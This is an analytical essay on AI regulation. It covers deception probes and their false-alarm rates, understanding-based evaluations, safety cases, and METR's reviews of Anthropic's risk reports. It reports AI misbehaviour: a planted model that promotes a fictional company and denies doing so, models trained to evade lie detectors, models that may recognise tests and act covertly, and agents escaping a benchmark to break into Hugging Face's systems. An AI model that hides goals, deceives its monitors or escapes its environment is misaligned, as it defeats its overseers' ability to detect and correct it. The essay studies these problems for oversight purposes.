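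However, a much simpler method did about as well on these eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method's median score was 91.3 percent, compared with 90.8 percent for the probe. Probes have a clearer advantage in monitoring agents. In one set of simulated tasks, some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden second goal. With false alarm rates set to 1 percent, the best probe for one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than another AI model that read the agent's actions. The AI monitor was not given the agent's reasoning, which would probably have helped it.

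In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on falsehoods that no researcher had planted. Several models developed in China repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions, even though they sometimes answer the same questions truthfully. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones almost perfectly in all but the smallest model. This was easier because the researchers left out every answer that their judge found partly deceptive. The result is still the best sign so far that probes trained on artificial lies can detect some real ones.

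### False alarms when deception is rare

A probe that works well in a study can be nearly useless as proof that a particular answer is deceptive. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers, or about 105 false alarms for each true one. A flagged answer therefore has less than a 1 percent chance of being deceptive.

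| Deceptive answers caught | False-alarm rate | Share of answers that are deceptive | True alarms per million answers | False alarms per million answers | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 1 |
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| 73.2% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 73 | 9,999 | 137 |

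Studies of probes often use roughly equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, so their headline scores don't reflect this problem. When deception is this rare, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500 to produce only one false alarm for each correct detection. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 32,000 honest answers without a false alarm.

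A probe can still be a good first filter because it takes little compute. If a second detector with the same accuracy checked only the flagged answers, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Two probes that read the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so the second detector should use different evidence, such as the written transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in real deployments.

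### Why a clean result does not clear a model

A clean result from a probe is informative only if the probe would have flagged a problem had there been one. Suppose again that a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim. If a probe detects 95 percent of models with such an aim and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent. But this estimate depends on the 95 percent detection rate applying to the model being audited, in the situation where the auditor tests it.

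Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that shows how this can fail. When its instructions said that the user was a business customer, it steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so. With users on the free tier, it behaved normally. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers, with a false alarm rate of 2 percent. When free users asked about the goal of promoting Bird Labs, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the model's denials. If an auditor posed as a free user, a clean result would leave the regulator's estimate at 10 percent, because the probe was no more likely to flag this model than an honest one.

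The probe may have been correct. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in its free-tier role, the model in some sense believed that it had no such goal. In that case the answer was not a lie, and even a perfect lie detector would have missed the danger. The concealment argument about behavioural tests depended on a model hiding its aim on purpose, but here the auditor can miss the aim even if the model isn't trying to hide it.

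Translating activations into text has a similar limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the backdoor's trigger, even if other methods can find the trigger in the model's activations.

Training can also make a working probe unreliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever the probe raises an alarm, the model can avoid the penalty by lying less, or by lying in a way that produces activations the probe doesn't recognise. Both reduce the number of alarms. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, a 2025 paper by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, found that training with lie detectors can lead to either outcome. Cooney and colleagues call training models to evade detection an important next step but did not do it themselves, so even their disappointing scores may overstate how well detection would work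 on a model trained that way.

A developer might put the same pressure on a model without meaning to. If the developer discards each version that a probe flags and tries again, it will eventually keep one that passes, whether or not that version is honest. Using some probes only in final audits would reduce this risk, but only if the developer doesn't use failed audits to guide retraining.

### From full explanation to practical tools

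For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to explain a network completely. At least one leading team has since turned to narrower goals. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said his team was moving towards problems that matter for the safety of current models and on which researchers can measure progress. Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the cases that influenced him.

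Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic recommend using translated activations mainly for auditing. An auditor can read the descriptions to form a hypothesis quickly and then check it with slower methods, as the researchers did with the rigged calculating tool.

Developers already use some of these tools. Anthropic used translated activations in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before release. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite production systems that use probes, including to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Blocking jailbreaks is easier than finding a hidden aim because developers can collect many real examples of jailbreaks and check whether the probe catches them.

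Computing power still limits what developers can monitor. In May 2026, translating a single activation meant generating about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to translate every activation in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also ruled out translating every activation during a model's training, although probes and sparse autoencoders might need little enough computation for that.

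## Should the law require developers to understand their models?

Evan Hubinger doubts that regulators can rely on behavioural tests of propensity, and in 2023 he proposed that they also examine what the developer knows. In an understanding-based evaluation, a developer would have to show that it understands what sort of model its training produced and why. Hubinger meant these evaluations to assess alignment, which is roughly whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions.

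Hubinger's reason was that checking a model for deception may be harder than training one that isn't deceptive. The checker has to catch a model that may be very good at avoiding detection, while a developer that prevents deception from arising may never have to deal with such a model. He worried that governments would settle on tests by outside auditors who see only a model's behaviour. If a model counted as safe once it passed those tests, developers would have little reason to work on preventing deception.

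The scheme would still include behavioural tests because, as Hubinger wrote in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he mostly trusts them to measure capabilities. The more capable a model was, the more its developer would have to explain. Hubinger expected the public to find this reasonable, since people don't usually accept powerful products whose makers can't say how they work.

### What would count as understanding?

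Hubinger wanted the standard to accept any method, because methods change and because developers would accept such a standard more readily. Developers could meet it, for example, through interpretability or through a well-supported argument about why a training process leads to a particular kind of model. The understanding had to be deep enough to catch dangerous failures, and he wasn't sure that anyone understood any model that well. He later added that the understanding should cover the worst case. An explanation that holds only on average, over a narrow set of situations, has much the same weakness as a behavioural test.

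He considered three existing techniques and found that none met these conditions:

- **Causal scrubbing** checks an explanation by scrambling the parts of a model's computation that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then seeing whether the behaviour survives. A developer could pass by claiming that every part matters, which leaves nothing to scramble. The technique also accepts only one form of explanation. Redwood Research was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations, which would partly close the loophole.
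- **Auditing games**, in which teams search for a planted objective, measure how good the auditors' tools are. They don't measure how well a developer understands a particular model.
- **Prediction** asks the developer to forecast how its model will behave in new situations. Skill at forecasting ordinary behaviour may not carry over to the dangerous case, which testers may be unable to stage. A developer could also forecast well by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one.

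Hubinger therefore had a demand but no way to measure whether a developer had met it, and he called this a major obstacle.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a more specific proposal in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that AI laws already call for proof of things that behavioural tests can't prove. Both work for Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company that would benefit if regulators wanted interpretability evidence. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), an earlier paper they wrote with a colleague, described a market in which auditors, certifiers and insurers would all rely on interpretability. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

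They rank an examiner's access to a model on five levels:

1. Asking the model questions and observing its answers.
2. Reading the developer's documents as well.
3. Seeing some of the model's internals, such as its activations.
4. Having the full weights, the training data and the details of training.
5. Having a state's legal power to inspect.

The "audit gap" is the difference between the level of access that a law's accepted evidence requires and the level that independent examiners can usually get. Seth and Sankarapu based the second level on the access that four organisations, including UK AISI and METR, routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They then coded 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks.

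| Code | Can an independent examiner check the claims? | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes, routinely | 0 | None |
| Green and amber | Some of them | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Amber | Partly, with better access | 16 | The EU's systemic-risk duties, South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Red | No, because examiners lack the access required | 3 | California's SB 53, the EU's high-risk duties |
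| Not coded | | 1 | A UN General Assembly resolution |

Singapore did best because tests can settle most of the claims in its toolkit, such as how a system performs on specified inputs or how large a measured bias is. Seth and Sankarapu think that behaviour can also show that a model has a capability but that, because of the concealment argument, behaviour can't show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive.

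That division doesn't cover claims that a model lacks a capability. They list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that behaviour can't support, whereas Hubinger thinks that testers can mostly establish it by fine-tuning a model to perform as well as it can. The disagreement matters for SB 53, under which developers mainly have to address dangerous capabilities.

The colours also depend less on the definition than on Seth and Sankarapu's reading of what each law demands. They say SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk duties accept evidence at the same two levels, behaviour and documents, but they code SB 53 red and the EU duties amber. They argue that SB 53 requires claims about hidden objectives, which nobody could verify at those levels.

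### What the laws say

SB 53 never mentions hidden objectives, but three provisions in the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), come close. A model that evades its developer's control can count as a catastrophic risk. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. A developer must also report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

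These provisions require developers to assess a risk and report any deception they discover, but not to prove that there is none. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't require proof either, since it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that carefully but wrongly concluded that its model had no hidden aim would probably not violate the ban by saying so.

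California's SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, although only the state's Attorney General can sue. Seth and Sankarapu also say, incorrectly, that the state dropped civil penalties when SB 53 replaced the vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 was one of only four entries, out of 21, that they checked against the primary legal texts.

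Their reading of the EU AI Act has a similar problem. They cite Article 14, under which people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, and object that the Act sets no standard of accuracy for the interpretation. The objection is fair, since a provider could supply a heat map of the words that most affected a decision, which would prove very little about how the model reached it. But the article is about helping someone like a loan officer make sense of a credit score, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't require anyone to explain the model's internal computation. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require proof that a hidden aim is absent.

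So "now demands" is too strong. Seth and Sankarapu partly concede this when they accept that a developer can comply with these laws while the underlying claim remains unverified, and that many legislators chose to require a documented process for that reason. Their argument still supports a narrower but important point, that a company could comply fully with either law without anyone outside it knowing whether its model had a hidden aim.

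Developers themselves claim that their models lack certain problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in its models. Its four arguments are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the training these models received, and an alignment assessment. Only the last relies on examining the finished models. The arguments about training are the sort of explanation that Hubinger wanted a standard to accept, but they don't yet provide strong evidence. Anthropic concludes from them only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

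### A pilot for internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu don't ask for a legal mandate yet. They want lawmakers to say what each kind of evidence can establish, and they want the organisations that already test models voluntarily to try adding internal evidence. Their pilot works like this:

1. The developer makes a claim that an examiner can test, for example that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon.
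2. It supplies a linear probe that recognises such requests from the model's activations, a patching experiment that identifies which components produce the refusal, and a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.
3. An independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The probe must rank a relevant example above an irrelevant one at least 95 percent of the time.
4. The examiner repeats all three analyses inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed, within a fixed budget such as one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip.
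5. The examiner publishes the result even if the analyses fail.

The fixed minimums and compulsory publication are good features, because they prevent a developer from negotiating an easy test or hiding a bad result. But the pilot tests whether a model refuses weapons requests, which is behavior that testers can measure simply by making such requests. The protocol excludes any claim that an examiner can't decide on a set of test cases. That seems to exclude "this model has no hidden objective", the claim that motivated the paper. The pilot might show why a model refuses, and perhaps whether the refusal is robust, but it wouldn't close the gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe.

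Seth and Sankarapu's evidence that such methods are ready is also weaker than they suggest. Their 95 percent minimum draws on the study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose deception probe later did little better than guessing on models trained to deny secrets. They also cite Anthropic's audit of planted saboteurs as a success for evidence from inside models, but the auditor in that study read transcripts, not activations. They admit that the full protocol is not yet feasible for the largest models. Probes and smaller patching experiments can run in secure environments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching on models above about 400 billion is still a goal.

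### Arguments against a mandate

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he wanted interpretability to work like an MRI scan, revealing most of a model's faults. He opposed requiring such scans by law while it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability before release, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which were more responsible.

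The delay is uncomfortable given Amodei's own forecasts. He expected reliable scans within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. By September 2026, he was calling for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November, which do not include a compulsory scan: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

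In the debate over the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, one participant said that the code was meant to be outcome-based and could not prescribe interpretability. He said it included evaluations mainly because the AI Act mentions them. He added that interpretability techniques probably weren't good enough to be mandatory. The requirement that the code be outcome-based limits what its drafters can do under the Act, but it would not stop legislators from requiring interpretability in a new law.

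Ryan Greenblatt's objection would remain even if the science improved. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* presents his view that evidence from a model's internals alone won't persuade people to do anything costly. Suppose a tool trained to honestly report what a model knows warns that an action will have terrible consequences, but no human can see how, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that decision-makers would withdraw a valuable model on that basis, however well researchers had validated the tool. He thinks they would want to see the model do something bad that they could understand.

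He still thinks internal evidence can help testers find an input that makes the model misbehave, or can support one interpretation of misbehaviour they have already seen. But searching too hard for such an input is a mistake, because with enough effort a tester might make any model look misaligned.

### Two possible rules

The seriousness of these objections depends on what the law says. One rule might require every developer to use a particular technique, such as running a deception probe with a stated accuracy before release. Another might require the developer to explain what kind of model it has trained and why, and to demonstrate the explanation to an outside examiner by any method. Both rules specify mechanisms, but they fail in different ways.

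Immaturity is a bigger problem for the open rule than for a rule that requires a probe, because a developer can always run a probe, even if the result means little. Perhaps nobody can fully explain a frontier model, so a strict duty to do so would amount to a ban on releasing one. Some people would welcome that, but legislators should then debate it as a ban. A lenient duty would accept whatever explanation the company could write. Lawmakers could also set a later starting date. The outside audits that California dropped from SB 53 would have begun only in 2030. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, this would have given a young auditing industry time to grow. But a date that suits auditors may be too late for the models that worry Amodei.

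The risk of lock-in is a strong reason not to name a technique in the law. In 2024, sparse autoencoders might have looked like a sensible choice. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published poor results for them on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain models completely, towards work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. A statute written around either programme would have required companies to keep producing evidence that leading researchers had stopped relying on. The open rule mostly avoids this problem, although a regulator's guidance could reintroduce a favoured technique. Having no rule about understanding also risks lock-in, because it would leave behavioural testing as the established standard, which is what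 worried Hubinger.

Developers could game either rule. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company might train a model to produce activations that satisfy a probe but have nothing to do with the model's safety. Requiring three kinds of evidence to agree makes this harder. Under the open rule, a developer could offer what Sengupta and colleagues call "explanation theater", a convincing story that fails under scrutiny. Disclosure alone wouldn't prevent this. Amodei conceded of Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by the blogger Brittney Ball in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). An examiner would have to choose the tests. If a developer says that its model refuses dangerous requests because of a particular mechanism, the examiner could disable that mechanism and see whether the refusals stop. This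 test could expose a false explanation, but it wouldn't prove that an explanation was complete.

Either rule would require far more access than outsiders usually get. The open rule would require the most, because explaining why a model turned out as it did depends on training data and earlier versions. A recent investigation shows how little may be available. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A law requiring developers to explain a model would therefore also have to require them to keep it available. Amodei's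 proposal to embed evaluators with employee-like access would also help.

If the law names a technique, such as a probe, and requires a delay when a model fails it, the regulator doesn't have to convince anyone that the probe is right. Greenblatt partly anticipates this advantage when he notes that internal evidence could trigger a commitment that people made beforehand, perhaps even a binding contract. But the law might not last long if false alarms held up several harmless and profitable models. Under the open rule, an official would have to decide whether an explanation was good enough, and the developer would know much more about the model than the official did. The official would be in a stronger position if the internal evidence also predicted what the model did, which is the kind of evidence that Greenblatt thinks could convince people.

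### Explaining failures after they happen

Hubinger also suggested a more modest duty, which would require developers to explain failures after they happen. This avoids several of the objections, because the misbehaviour has already happened, so nobody has to rely on a probe to detect it, and the examiner has a definite question to ask. Current tools also work best on this kind of task, as with the rigged calculator and the unexpected answers in Russian. Lindsey describes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour as one of the team's present priorities.

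The obvious weakness is that the first failure might be irrecoverable. Hubinger accepted this, but hoped that a developer able to explain exactly why every past failure happened would understand its models well enough to prevent a catastrophic one. That understanding might not be enough, because a new kind of failure could have a new cause.

Such a duty would still require more than companies must now provide. For example, UK AISI's researchers couldn't test their suspicion about the cause of Mythos 5's attack without Anthropic's training data. A law requiring an explanation could let investigators see that data and test the company's explanation by retraining a smaller model without the examples suspected of causing the attack.

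## Can the law regulate how developers manage risk instead?

A regulator may not be able to measure how often a model will cause a disaster or identify which technique would prevent one. It can still require the developer to find and manage its own risks, as the EU and the American states mostly do. Supporters argue that such requirements suit AI better than any fixed rule would.

### Leashes and guardrails

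Coglianese and Crum make the fullest version of that argument in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They use "guardrail" to mean a fixed rule about design or performance, such as a ban on facial recognition or a set standard for training data. A "leash" is a duty on the firm to keep monitoring its system and to correct it, and the regulator checks that the firm does so.

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for any regulator to write fixed rules for all of it. A film recommender, a skin cancer detector and a chatbot have little in common, and even similar models can behave differently because of small changes in their design, data or training. Firms also retrain their models, and users find new uses for them. Regulators write standards by generalising, which works when products are fairly stable and fail for reasons that people understand. Coglianese and Crum also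 conclude that a clumsy rule could do harm. If the law banned developers from using any data about race, a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the developer might no longer be able to check whether it did.

These premises support leashes better for some kinds of harm than for others. Variety is a reason not to write one rule for all AI, but it's a weak reason not to write a rule for a particular use. Coglianese and Crum accept this. They would expect an AI braking system to pass the ordinary test for brakes, and they can imagine a rule requiring chatbots to give crisis line details to anyone who asks about self-harm. Variety also matters less for the catastrophes in the American state laws, which already name a few specific harms. But regulators have no way to measure how likely those harms are, and a duty to manage risk doesn't give them one.

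One of their own examples shows how a leash can fail. In 2018, a self-driving car being tested in Arizona killed a woman crossing a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was, and the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have led to more testing at night. It might have, but the car already had a human supervisor, and a written plan would probably have listed her as a safeguard.

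There is some evidence that management requirements have reduced harm in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Lori Bennear, which found less toxic pollution in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and a 2017 study that linked food safety planning rules to fewer illnesses. Both findings count against the view that such rules only produce paperwork. But pollution and food poisoning are common enough for researchers to count, while AI catastrophes are too rare to study this way.

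### The four parts of a safety case

A law could satisfy itself with a vague plan, or it could demand a full safety case. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules didn't make companies think about the safety of a whole system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

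- The objectives say what must be true for the system to be safe enough.
- The arguments explain why it is true.
- The evidence supports each step of the arguments.
- The scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds, such as who can use the system and with what safeguards.

The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. California's SB 53 doesn't require that explanation.

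Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case is about outcomes, while the National Academies classify rules that require one as management rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the document makes a claim about an outcome, but the developer's legal duty is to produce a convincing document. The value of that duty depends on what happens when the reader isn't convinced. If the regulator can then block the release, a safety case works like a licence application.

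### A case that a model cannot do the harm

Suppose a developer wants to release a small chatbot and must show that it can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. The objective below and the two safety margins in the scope come from an illustration by Buhl and colleagues. The scores are made up.

1. **Objective.** The chance that the chatbot causes an event that kills 1,000 people is below one in 10 million a year.
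2. **Scope.** Anyone can use the chatbot through the developer's website, but nobody outside the company has the weights. The case allows for one year of better prompts and tools, and for further training with 10 percent of the original compute.
3. **Argument.** Experts judge that a model is no real help to an amateur unless it can solve at least half of a set of laboratory problems. This model solves far fewer, and would still do so after the improvements that the scope allows for.
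4. **Evidence.** After fine-tuning to bring out its full ability, the model solves 12 of 200 problems, or 6 percent. Past trends suggest that prompts and tools could add 15 percentage points and further training 10, which makes 31 percent.

The case succeeds, since 31 is well below 50. If the developer's next model solves 30 percent of the problems, the same allowance means it could reach 55 percent, so the developer can't reuse the argument, even though the model is below the experts' line at release. The first case could also fail early if somebody found a way of prompting the old model that added 45 points. The assumption about prompts would then be wrong, and the developer would have to write a new case.

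There is also a gap between the evidence and the objective, because nothing in a test score of 6 percent yields a figure of one in 10 million. That step depends entirely on the experts' judgement about where danger begins. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that they are wrong, and that if they are, the risk of disaster is one in 1,000 a year. This possibility alone contributes

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

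a year, which is ten times the limit. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to be more than 99.99 percent sure of the experts' judgement, and it's hard to think of any claim about frontier AI that deserves so much confidence. A much looser objective would be more honest, though also harder to defend in public.

Once a model can do the harm, the developer must argue instead that safeguards will prevent the harm, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause it. Suppose the developer has three safeguards against misuse, and each misses one dangerous request in 100. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous request in a million gets past all three, but if the same prompts defeat all three, the figure could be as high as one in 100. The safety case would therefore need evidence that the safeguards fail independently, and that they hold up against people who keep trying.

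Safeguards against misuse don't help much if the danger is that an agent does harm on its own initiative. The developer then has to either make a claim about the model's propensities or show that monitoring would catch the agent in time. Propensities are what behavioural tests measure least reliably. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. They also acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do.

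### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is close to a safety case for its most capable models. Its section on misalignment makes eight linked claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Later claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in several of the remaining cases. The report calls safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against unknown pervasive misalignment, where they would matter most. Anthropic also acknowledges that the models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, that this ability could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

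In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

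METR accepted an argument based on what the model cannot do. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and METR doubted the arguments that would have to replace it. The review is therefore less reassuring than its main conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording after the company's comments but none of its conclusions. Still, METR could not show readers everything it had relied on. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review can learn that these examples exist and that they suggest weaker monitoring,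 but can't judge how bad they are.

METR has reviewed other parts of Anthropic's reports with different access:

| Published | Question | What METR used | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Could Opus 4.6 or a weaker model cause a catastrophe by automating research? | The February report and some private material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Could misaligned models cause a catastrophe? | The internal August report only | Risk low, but the report was far from adequate |
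| November 2026 | Could the models of July cause a catastrophe by automating research? | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report relied on a survey that had poorly framed questions and too few staff, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. The review did some good, since METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

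METR accepted the conclusion that risk was low in all three reviews, but in the first two it found that Anthropic hadn't demonstrated this. Both of those reports would have met a legal requirement that an auditor find the risk low, but not a requirement that the auditor find that the developer had proved it. Legislators who require audits need to specify which of these findings they want.

A British air disaster shows why the second question matters. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe. Those who wrote it had treated the work as a paper exercise to confirm that assumption. An AI developer with a good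 record so far could easily make the same mistake.

### Who sets the standard?

A management requirement is only as strict as the standard the firm has to meet, and firms mostly write their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's latest policy abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin adds that the company wrote a second, weaker framework for compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. He may be right, since a rigid promise can become foolish when the technology changes, but the public can't rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite when keeping it becomes expensive.

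Anthropic's August report also lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A revised threshold may be better than the old one, but it is awkward for the company to both set the threshold and decide whether it has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

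Governments could set the safety objective and leave developers to argue that their systems meet it. This wouldn't make the risk any easier to measure, but it would stop a company from changing the objective when it disliked the result.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes dividing the work further by adding private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that it thinks can deliver them. Every AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules and enforce them. The government would check the regulators' results and could take away the licence of one whose clients fall short of those outcomes. Private regulators could pay for technical staff that a public agency can't afford, and they would compete to find cheaper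 or better methods.

The scheme should work best for harms the government can count. If it wanted fewer cases of AI-assisted fraud, for example, it could compare the records of each regulator's clients and act within a year or two. But good and bad regulators would probably both have no catastrophes on their records for a decade. Developers could then choose whichever regulator was cheaper or less strict, and the government would have to judge each regulator by its methods, which requires much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

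### How much an audit can promise

The word "audit" can mean a few days with a company's documents or months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference. At AAL-1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and considers risks across the whole company. Audits at these two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. At AAL-4, the auditor would monitor continuously and could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

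Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. The best available audit of a frontier developer therefore still depends partly on the company's honesty.

They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, METR saw the unredacted report and an internal review of it, and interviewed staff. The October 2026 review relied on the report alone, so it is very unlikely to rank higher.

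A whole-company audit is useful because an accurate finding about one system can mislead. A company's public chatbot might be well controlled while a more dangerous model runs inside the company with fewer restrictions. Findings can also go out of date, for instance if the company connects the chatbot to a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues say that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks, and that each audit should therefore state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. An annual audit, like the one Illinois requires, could be out of date for most of the year unless major changes also triggered a new review.

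Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger role for auditors. The levels are still useful because they make an auditor state what it did not check.

### Auditors who depend on the company

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

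METR publicly called the report far from adequate, which counts against the idea that METR simply says what Anthropic wants. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be careful, even if its staff are honest.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows that this kind of dependence can distort audits. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were usually higher. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much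 more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

Lawmakers could copy the first two changes fairly easily by charging developers a levy and letting a public body choose the auditor. Repeating the measurements is harder, because an inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney but can only give another opinion on whether a model is misaligned. The Gujarat result is also a warning about regulatory markets, in which the developer chooses and pays its own regulator.

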